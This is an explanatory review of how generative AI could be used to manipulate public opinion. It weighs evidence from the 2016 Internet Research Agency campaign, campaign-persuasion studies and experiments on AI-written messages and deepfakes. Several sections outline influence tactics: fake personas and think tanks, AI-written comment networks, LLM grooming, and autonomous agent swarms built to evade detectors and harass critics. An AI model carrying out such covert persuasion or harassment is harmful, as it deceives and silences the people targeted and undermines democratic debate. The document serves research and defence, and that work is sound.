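# Generative AI and the manipulation of public opinion: mechanisms, evidence and the national-security case

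## Influence operations before generative AI and what the new tools change

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. People have used them to write political articles, run fake personas on social media, fake recordings of politicians and argue with individual voters. Intelligence agencies, researchers and AI companies have warned that these uses could shift public opinion or deepen political divisions, often without the audience knowing who is responsible. Judging these warnings requires some knowledge of earlier campaigns and their effects. Governments and private groups ran covert online campaigns for years when people still wrote the posts, and political scientists have measured fairly well how far campaigning of any kind moves voters.

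### Terms and measures

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Propaganda is a wider term that covers both signed and unsigned messages. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in an actor's own interest. A candidate's television advertisement is open persuasion, because viewers know who paid for it and can discount it accordingly. Audiences of covert persuasion lack the information to do this. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading.

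Concealment and falsehood often go together, but not always. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, bought a Facebook ad in the name of an African American group: "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote." A fact-checker could do little with this message because it consisted of an opinion and an instruction, and only its stated source was false. A man in Florida, posing as Hillary Clinton's campaign, spread the slogan "Avoid the line. Vote from home" on social media, which was false as well as covert. The agency's staff worked largely through personas, which are invented identities with a name, a history and a style that an operator uses to run an account or sign articles.

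Some operations aim more to set people against each other than to persuade them. Researchers call the result polarisation, and they measure two kinds. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy questions. If Democrats average 25 and Republicans 75 on a 0 to 100 scale of support for a border wall, the distance is 50 points. Affective polarisation is the dislike and distrust that supporters of one side feel for the other. Surveys usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a party or politician from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. People can agree about taxes and still loathe each other, so a campaign might change one measure without changing the other. Definitions vary between studies. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow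 and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measures issue polarisation by how closely a person's opinions match those of their own party.

### Five links from message to outcome

Any campaign that hopes to change a country's politics has to get through five links:

1. Production: someone makes the content.
2. Distribution: someone puts it where the audience might find it, through accounts, websites or paid ads.
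3. Exposure: people see or hear it, in some number, some number of times, for some length of time.
4. Persuasion: it changes what they believe or how they feel.
5. Outcome: they act differently, by switching their vote or staying at home for example, and enough of them do so to matter.

Goldstein and colleagues use a similar chain to sort possible defences. Their chain starts earlier, with building a language model and gaining access to it, and ends at belief. The links are worth separating because losses multiply. If one person in ten sees a message and one in a hundred of those changes their mind, the campaign has persuaded one person in a thousand. Evidence about one link is also weak evidence about the next. A count of fake posts is evidence about production and distribution. An experiment that pays people to read a message measures persuasion when exposure is guaranteed, but real propagandists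 can't guarantee that people will see their messages.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016

The agency's 2016 campaign is the usual benchmark for what human staff could do. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 32 million Americans could have seen its content on Twitter in the eight months before the vote. Both figures count anyone who might have come across even a single post.

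Eady and colleagues used a YouGov survey that questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from every account those users followed and picked out the ones from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. These data show what could have appeared in a person's timeline, but not what the person read.

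Exposure to Russian posts was very uneven. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of it, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway, had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median timeline held no Russian posts.

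The researchers compared each person's answers before and after the months of exposure. Respondents gave their own positions on eight issues, on scales from 0 to 100, and placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales. The researchers used the distance between the two candidates' placements to measure perceived polarisation. Exposure had no detectable relationship with respondents' own positions or with perceived polarisation. The estimated shift in vote choice was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

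This is good evidence against a large effect and much weaker evidence against a small one. The tests could exclude relationships above 0.2 standard deviations on all but one of the 18 attitude and polarisation measures, but 0.2 is a high limit, since Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01. Exposure to the posts was not random, so the comparison cannot establish cause and effect. It also covers only Twitter posts and leaves out the hacking that accompanied them. Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that the campaign did most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so feeding distrust of elections.

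Eady and colleagues did not test turnout separately. They counted abstention only as one of several ways a respondent could move away from their first preference. Later writers sometimes overstate the result. For example, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing no detectable effect on turnout.

Kim and colleagues found lower turnout among Facebook users who had seen voter-suppression ads before the 2016 election. About 13,500 volunteers used a tool that recorded the ads on their screens in the six weeks before the vote. The researchers identified 59,771 voter-suppression ads, which called for a boycott, deceived people about voting, promoted third-party candidates, or attacked a candidate in messages aimed at that candidate's own side. All came from groups that had filed no campaign disclosures, including the Internet Research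 Agency. The researchers then checked official records of who voted and weighted the comparison group to match on 35 characteristics. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen such an ad and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points. Among non-white voters in battleground-state counties where minorities form the majority, the gap was 17.3 points, though some of the subgroup estimates are imprecise.

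The two findings can both be right, because paid ads that tell a chosen group not to vote differ from a mixed stream of tweets that mostly reached committed Republicans. But the turnout gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Advertisers may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote in ways that 35 characteristics fail to capture, although a check against 2012 turnout gave little sign of this. Turnout among people who saw the suppression ads also did not differ significantly from turnout among people who saw no political ads. And Kim and colleagues equate the gap with some 4.7 million lost votes nationally, which is roughly the result of applying it to every adult in the country, including the many who never saw such an ad. Covert operators may still be able to reduce turnout in narrow groups, and this would probably work better than trying to convert voters.

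### How far ordinary campaigning moves voters

Open campaigns have far more money and attention than covert ones, yet they still persuade few people. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 49 field experiments on real campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. Its best estimate is that these have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election, though there is less evidence on television and online ads. Contact many months ahead sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigning had real effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

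Survey experiments find slightly larger effects, in part because they guarantee exposure and ask for an answer straight away. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people, some of whom watched a car-insurance commercial instead. The ads moved vote intention by 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coppock and colleagues also found little sign that the ads worked much better on any particular group. That counts against Kim and colleagues' argument that small averages hide large effects on the right targets, though ads may affect turnout differently from candidate preference.

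Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, draw on a testing company's complete archive of 146 experiments by Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in that year's lower-level races and 2.3 points in the lower-level races of 2018. These are immediate effects, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in the field. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. That seems fair for a presidential race, and perhaps a little low for obscure candidates when the survey comes right after the ad.

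Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on turnout, candidate favourability or either kind of polarisation. Their estimates ruled out a change in polarisation above 0.043 standard deviations, about two years' worth of the long-run rise in American affective polarisation. One reason for the lack of a detectable effect may be that only 26% of the presidential ads Facebook users saw were designed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and most went to the party's own supporters. Still, Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that the ads were worth their cost, since the range of estimates extended to 30 net votes per 1,000 dollars. Even a tiny effect can be worth buying if the price is low enough, and generative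 models can lower that price.

### What generative models do

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The same model can then draft a news story, translate it, rewrite it in the slang of a particular town, and answer readers' objections in the voice of a persona. Multimodal models handle several media, so a user can ask for a photograph of an event that never happened or a speech in someone else's voice. Output that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not is called a deepfake. A crude deepfake from 2022 appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender.

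The clearest saving is in production. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled a propagandist's costs and found that a language model saves money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. Distribution also gets easier, because investigators have often caught campaigns by their copied-and-pasted text, and a model can word every post differently. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the 2016 operation faced limits of cost, pace and trial and error because it relied on human staff, and that AI could lift those limits and even allow swarms of accounts to coordinate among themselves. Cheaper posts do not necessarily get more exposure, because people have limited time to read them, and rival campaigns and newsrooms have the same tools. Experiments are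 needed to determine whether machine-made messages also persuade better.

### The early warnings

Researchers predicted much of this. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version until November, citing, among other risks, its possible use to produce misleading news. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of how language models could change disinformation. That October the centre, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought 30 specialists together for a workshop. In the resulting report, Goldstein and colleagues predicted a larger and more varied set of propagandists, a bigger role for firms that sell propaganda as a service, larger campaigns, and one-to-one conversations with targets.

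Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise inherently speculative and listed unknowns, including when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public and whether propagandists would do better with purpose-built models. ChatGPT had already been public for several weeks when the report appeared in January 2023. Musser concluded later that year that even states running many large operations would gain little financially from training their own models, and that monitoring by AI companies would add little to propagandists' costs as long as freely available models offered an alternative. Olejnik (2025) has since shown in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messaging in character, without human raters to check it. The design of the persona mattered more than the choice of model. When the personas had to answer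 counter-arguments, their output kept more closely to their ideology and became more extreme. Olejnik adds that this consistency also gives investigators a pattern to look for.

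## How generative models could shift opinion: the proposed mechanisms

Small, freely available models can already write political messages in character, but writing messages is only the first of the five links between a campaign and its outcome. Researchers have proposed several ways generative models could help with the other four. Most of these are old techniques that used to need a large staff. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that the models can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

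### Cheap volume and translation

The simplest proposed mechanism is that generative models let operators produce more text. An operator who can write ten times as many posts can run more accounts, react to news faster and find out by trial and error which wordings people share. Translation lets the operator do the same in countries where it has no native speakers.

These mechanisms matter only if a shortage of content was holding the campaign back, and often the main obstacle is something else. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, puts out huge numbers of crude ads. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company's automated systems typically block these ads before anyone sees them. Meta is assessing its own systems here, but if it is right, Doppelganger fails at distribution and would gain little from producing more content.

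Translation has limits too. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI-run propaganda might develop in Africa, with Mali and Ethiopia as its main cases. It points out that a grammatical sentence may still fail to persuade anyone in a particular place. Models have less training data in many African languages than in English and perform worse in them, and their factual and cultural mistakes can give a persona away. However, the shortage of data also weakens automated moderation in those languages, and a propagandist can hire local people or write in French. The models' weaknesses therefore protect speakers of these languages less than one might expect.

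### Invented people and institutions

An invented source helps persuade people by hiding who is really speaking, and a convincing profile helps the account survive moderation. Stolen photographs and thin biographies used to expose fake accounts, but models can now generate original photographs and fuller biographies.

Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its 2026 report. One Russian network created Instagram personas with matching AI-generated photographs, biographies and videos of the invented person talking to the camera. The personas promoted the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel, which published an index of countries' sovereignty. The network's operators also placed papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising but had only about 200 followers on Facebook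 and 200 on Instagram.

A believable source still needs someone with an audience to pass its material on. An institute may do better at this than a lone persona, because journalists and officials are used to quoting institutes. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a "Social Research Center" that Russian operatives apparently controlled through an invented identity. They recruited people in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI can tell, didn't know whom they were working for. These recruits seem to have produced much of the centre's published research without AI, so much of its credibility came from their honest work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) groups this case with an Iranian operation that used fake journalists to plant articles. Checking who founded and funds an institute may expose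 it, but someone must first have a reason to check.

### Tailoring and conversation

Campaigns could also fit the message to the audience. A model can turn one argument into a version for farmers and another for students at almost no cost. This helps only if different people respond to different arguments, the operator knows which arguments work on whom, and each version reaches the right people. The tests of 2016 presidential ads cast doubt on the first condition, and Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, notes that personalisation has also added little in experiments with language models.

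Schroeder and colleagues suggest, in the version of their swarm article that *Science* published in January 2026, that agents could also adapt misleading claims to the language and emotions of each community, leaving them with incompatible pictures of events. This would push groups apart without converting anyone. Who seems to be speaking may also matter more than the argument. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that in divided societies, where people trust their own circle more than institutions, the voice of "someone like me" could carry extra weight, though a cultural mistake would also do more to undermine the message.

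Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. Human canvassers can do this too, but few campaigns can afford enough of them. Olejnik imagines a local candidate whose chatbot discusses housing with voters on social media. When one voter turns out to care more about schools than transport, the chatbot adapts its housing argument to suit. Experiments have found sizeable shifts in preference after conversations with chatbots. Olejnik attributes these largely to the number of plausible factual claims a model can produce, some of which may be false.

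Although this mechanism is strong on persuasion, it has difficulty reaching voters, who must answer a stranger's account about politics and then keep answering. Olejnik's claim that the whole operation could run on one laptop is fair for the writing, but an operator also needs accounts in good standing and voters who want to talk. Olejnik also expects every side in an election to use such tools, which would cancel out some of the effects. An operator could find listeners more easily by slanting the answers of a chatbot that people already consult. LLM grooming attempts this by placing large amounts of slanted text online so that AI models absorb and repeat it.

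### False consensus

People treat other people's opinions as evidence, usually with good reason. A crowd of fake accounts exploits this habit. It mainly makes a message more persuasive, but it can also increase the message's exposure, because platforms tend to promote posts that attract many likes and comments.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a dam is safe, and so puts the chance that it is unsafe at 50%. Anyone who investigates the dam independently reaches the right answer 60% of the time. If one investigator says it is unsafe, the reader should move to 60%, because that report is 1.5 times as likely if the dam is unsafe as if it is safe (0.6 divided by 0.4). If ten people investigate separately and all say it is unsafe, the reader can multiply ten such factors. This gives odds of about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), or a probability of about 98%.

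Now suppose that only one person investigated and the other nine repeated what they had heard. The reader should then stop at 60%. If a single operator wrote all ten posts, and would have written them regardless of the dam's condition, they contain no information about the dam and the reader should stay at 50%. All of these cases can look the same on a screen, and a reader who takes the posts for ten separate judgements will end up at 98% in each of them.

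Most real crowds fall somewhere in between, because people read the same news and talk to each other. If *n* equally accurate people estimate a number, such as the cost of repairing the dam, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are equivalent to 3.6, and a million to slightly less than five.

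A few fake crowds could also make honest ones much less informative, because readers who suspect manipulation have reason to discount unanimous posts. If the reader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that one operator controls all ten accounts and wants to call the dam unsafe, ten posts saying "unsafe" should raise the reader's confidence that it is unsafe to only about 61%. Ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time would all say "unsafe" less than 1% of the time even if the dam were unsafe, whereas the operator's accounts always would. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue in *Science* that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgements, and that coordinated accounts erode that independence.

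Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people notice when agreeing sources are not independent. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement went back to a single primary source as when it came from independent ones. This supports the first half of the mechanism, that people overcount voices, but it is weaker evidence on whether unknown accounts can change someone's politics.

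*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) is closer to the case of hidden machine participants. The experiment placed language-model agents in groups of people who were settling on shared conventions. The agents had no special role as mediators, but they changed which conventions emerged. The effect did not rise steadily with the share of agents in the group. Conventions are probably easier to shift than political opinions, because people adopt conventions to agree with others, while political opinions often rest on years of party loyalty.

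Influence operators already try to make their accounts look popular. Meta removed an Israeli influence-for-hire network whose automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments on its main accounts' posts, a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but some of those followers may also have been fake.

A false consensus might also reach people indirectly. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits direct exposure. But the people online include many journalists, politicians and teachers, who may mistake posts from fake accounts for national opinion and repeat their claims on the radio, where listeners cannot see the accounts that made them.

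### Flooding and harassment

Flooding fills feeds and search results with so much material that people struggle to find reliable information or stop trying, so it can work without changing anyone's mind. Governments did this before they had language models. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe an Ethiopian government "media army", with paid activists and influencers, that tries to dominate attention and crowd out competing accounts. They expect that AI could make the work cheaper and faster.

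Flooding should work best on new or obscure subjects, where few good sources exist and ranking systems have little information to use. On other subjects, people can turn to news outlets they already know. Schroeder and colleagues point out in *Science* that this defence may shift attention towards celebrities and politicians while ordinary users lose their audience. They also note that platforms would lose money if many users left. That gives companies a reason to act, though Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep fake activity at a profitable level rather than eliminate it. Fakes can help a propagandist even after they are exposed, because they increase distrust and make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as false, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

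Meta uses the term "brigading" for coordinated harassment that tries to intimidate and silence people, often through repeated private messages or large numbers of comments. A related tactic, mass reporting, abuses a platform's complaint system to get someone's posts or account taken down. Generative models could write abuse that varies from account to account and responds to what the victim says, so that it looks like spontaneous public anger.

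A harassment campaign only has to reach one person. It succeeds if a journalist drops a story or a candidate withdraws, even if no voter saw the messages. It mostly avoids the losses that build up between mass-producing messages and persuading a mass audience, so harassment may be one of the more practical uses of generative models. Filters can stop many of the messages, but a reporter who blocks strangers will also miss some sources. Schroeder and colleagues warn that victims may have left public life by the time investigators can tell an AI campaign from real criticism, but they cite no case of this happening.

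### The AI swarm argument

The *Science* article argues that these mechanisms become more dangerous when a single system runs them together. It relies on agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
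3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies;
4. need very little human oversight;
5. can operate across several platforms.

The argument rests on five technical advances. Agents can now coordinate without constant central command, so one operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to local conditions and occasionally synchronise. They can map social networks and identify the communities most worth joining. They can imitate people well enough to evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. They can test many versions of a message, perhaps through millions of small trials, and spread the best one. Because they can run continuously, they can also stay in a community for a long time and gradually change how its members talk.

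Meta's experience so far fits poorly with the claim about detection, although the company can describe only the networks it caught. It says it found its 2026 networks through behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, and that AI has not made these signals easy to hide.

The claim about self-improvement has a different weakness, which is that agents need a measurable result to learn from. An operator can easily count likes and replies but can almost never see whether a vote changed. A swarm could therefore become very good at attracting attention without persuading anybody, and the posts with the most replies may be getting them from people who disagree.

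Schroeder and colleagues call the ways they think AI swarms could harm democracy "conditional claims". The swarms could create a false impression of consensus, split people into communities with separate versions of reality, carry out mass harassment and drive people out of public debate. In the most extreme projection, coordinated efforts to cast doubt on courts or electoral commissions could lead people to accept a postponed election. The extent of any harm would depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate accounts.

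The article presents a narrower set of developments as documented: deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, persuasion by language models in laboratory settings, and pro-Kremlin websites that seem to exist mainly for AI companies' web crawlers. None of these requires a swarm. The article's wording is sometimes firmer than its caveat. For example, it states without qualification that citizens update their opinions more in response to peer norms than to evidence.

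### Botnets, directed personas and swarms

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, two of whom also led the *Science* article, have since made its definition testable. They look for multiple agents, coordination, persistence, adaptation and "collective agency", meaning that the system can divide up tasks and revise its tactics with less human direction. Each can be present to varying degrees. They no longer require the system to work across platforms.

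A traditional botnet has many accounts and some coordination, but it repeats central messages on a schedule and learns nothing from the response. Above it they set out a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of AI-supported personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to results, with reduced supervision.
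4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, a level that the paper regards as speculative.

The Burke Institute network fits the second level. As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from a *New York Times* investigation published in September 2026 and reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that agents built on freely available Chinese models had handled every stage of several campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating posts. They traced the campaigns, which they described as crude, to the Iranian and Chinese states and two private Israeli companies. This sounds like the third level, but their account does not establish that the agents changed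 tactics in response to results.

Other details make the campaigns look less autonomous. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta describes what appears to be the same network, with 35 accounts on Facebook and Instagram and 79,400 followers on Instagram. It attributes the activity to "operators" and says only that AI generated some of the content.

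One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, says in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) that the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of them worked, and the agents had little success. Sellek has an obvious interest in playing the episode down. But if IntelEye did buy the accounts, its agents did not handle every stage, and the company still had to pay for accounts, which are among the scarcer things a campaign needs.

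Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and models to come before true swarms. In these "cyborg" operations, influencers, activists and local-language specialists would provide accounts, judgement and an audience that already trusts them, while models would draft posts in any number of variations. Ethiopia's media army already has people in most of these roles. Platforms would also find such a campaign harder to police, because many of its accounts would belong to real people who had chosen to post what the model wrote.

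## Experiments with AI-written messages, images and video

A machine-written message still has to change its readers' minds, no matter who posts it. Researchers can test this effect fairly directly by showing people one fixed item, such as an article or a video clip, and then asking what they think.

### How the experiments work

In a typical study, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which reads the message, or to a control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, party, earlier opinions and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

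Researchers usually report the result as a percentage-point effect, which is the treatment group's figure minus the control group's. If 45% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group support a policy, the effect is 5 points. If average support on a scale from 0 to 100 is 45 in the treatment group and 40 in the control group, the effect is also 5 points, but it may mean that everyone became slightly more supportive and nobody switched from opposing the policy to supporting it.

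A single forced exposure works well for comparing two messages, since the artificial setting affects both groups alike. But as with the survey tests of campaign ads, guaranteed exposure and immediate questions make effects look larger than they would be in a real campaign, and immediate questions can't show how long an effect lasts. Exposure is also usually brief. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* includes a review of ten years of such experiments in one leading journal, which found a median exposure of 101 seconds. A real campaign could have a larger effect than a single exposure because it can send the same person many messages.

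### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. They started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles on the same topic.

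In December 2021, researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main claims of articles on six topics, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person read articles on two of the topics and answered the questions on the other four without reading anything. The answers given without reading served as the control.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
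|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article per topic from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

The 52.7% figure overstates the model's performance. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best articles, and the highest of three noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. A propagandist would have to run a survey first or guess which articles were best.

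The near-doubling of agreement is also a poor guide to how easily propaganda changes political opinions. Few Americans have a settled view on who promised to fund the wall, so one article may be their only information, and the question repeats the article's claim. The comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists is more informative. GPT-3 did almost as well with very little human help, although only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy.

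### AI and human writers on familiar policies

Effects are much smaller on policies that people already have opinions about. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read either a short argument for it or an irrelevant text, and rated their support again. Compared with the irrelevant text, the AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The average effect was 3.2 points in the third experiment, which covered four other policies, including a carbon tax.

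The first two experiments also tested messages written by ordinary people, who competed for a $100 bonus in the smoking experiment. The human messages had effects of 3.4 and 2.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from those of the AI messages. In the gun-control experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Without being told who wrote each message, readers rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of the human messages.

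All the messages argued for the policy, and in the first two experiments the AI messages worked best on Democrats and on people who already leaned towards the policy. The averages therefore overstate how well the messages persuaded opponents. Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). Bai and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since other research has found little evidence of demand effects in online survey experiments, but they recommend further tests.

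Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including Goldstein's and Bai's, with 17,422 participants in total. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the pooled data show no clear difference. About three-quarters of the variation between comparisons was not due to sampling error. When the researchers considered the model, topic and format together, conversations did better than single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for a reliable analysis of this kind.

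An average difference near zero means that AI and people were about equally persuasive, but it doesn't show how much either changed people's views. This evidence suggests that a propagandist who replaces writers with a model would gain more from lower costs than from stronger messages.

### Larger models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. They used 24 models in April and May 2024. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret but which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. The models wrote 720 messages on ten policy questions. Each of 25,982 American adults read one AI message, one human message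 or nothing, then gave their opinion on one of the questions.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). A different curve fitted the data better and flattened out sooner. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would move opinion less than one point further than a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would move it about 1.25 points further than the 300-billion model.

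The researchers detected no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3 Opus and a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. No model significantly outperformed the human writers. The only feature of the messages that predicted a model's persuasiveness was whether they met the basic requirements of being coherent, on topic and in favour of the assigned position. The largest models already had perfect scores on this measure, which may be why extra size helped so little.

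These results support the view that a propagandist doesn't need a leading company's model to write a single post. They are weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which differ from those of 2024 in much more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues gave all the open models the same further training, so the experiment couldn't measure how much a model would gain from training aimed at persuasion.

### Tailored messages

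The evidence on tailoring is more mixed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected up to nine details about each participant, such as age, education and party, and gave them to GPT-4, which wrote a message on the spot. Some participants read a message tailored to their true details, others read one tailored to false details, and a third group read the best general-purpose message GPT-4 could write. If messages based on false details persuade just as well as those based on true ones, the match between message and reader does not explain their success.

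Across four issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by an average of 4.8 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1 and the general ones by 6.2. The correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from either of the others, but the wrongly tailored ones did significantly worse than the general ones. On sanctions against China, even the correctly tailored messages were clearly less persuasive than the general ones, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may write for a stereotype of each group, which could put off members who don't fit it.

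Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report four studies that favour political ads matched to the reader's personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues that also found an advantage for messages matched to a psychological profile.

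Tailoring messages to personality may work better than tailoring them to age or party. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), agree that their experiment does not rule out effective AI tailoring. But if an operator guesses readers' personalities wrongly, the campaign could do worse than one that sends everyone the same good message.

### Whether people recognise fake video

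With video, viewers may notice something wrong with the picture or the voice. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this with 2,215 recruited participants, mostly using real and invented speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, half the speeches were fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound.

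People evidently relied more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said. An invented quotation may therefore be harder to detect in print than in a video, but more convincing voices reduce the difference. In a later experiment, participants recognised 83% of the deepfakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found a similar figure for sound alone, with 529 listeners spotting 73% of speech deepfakes.

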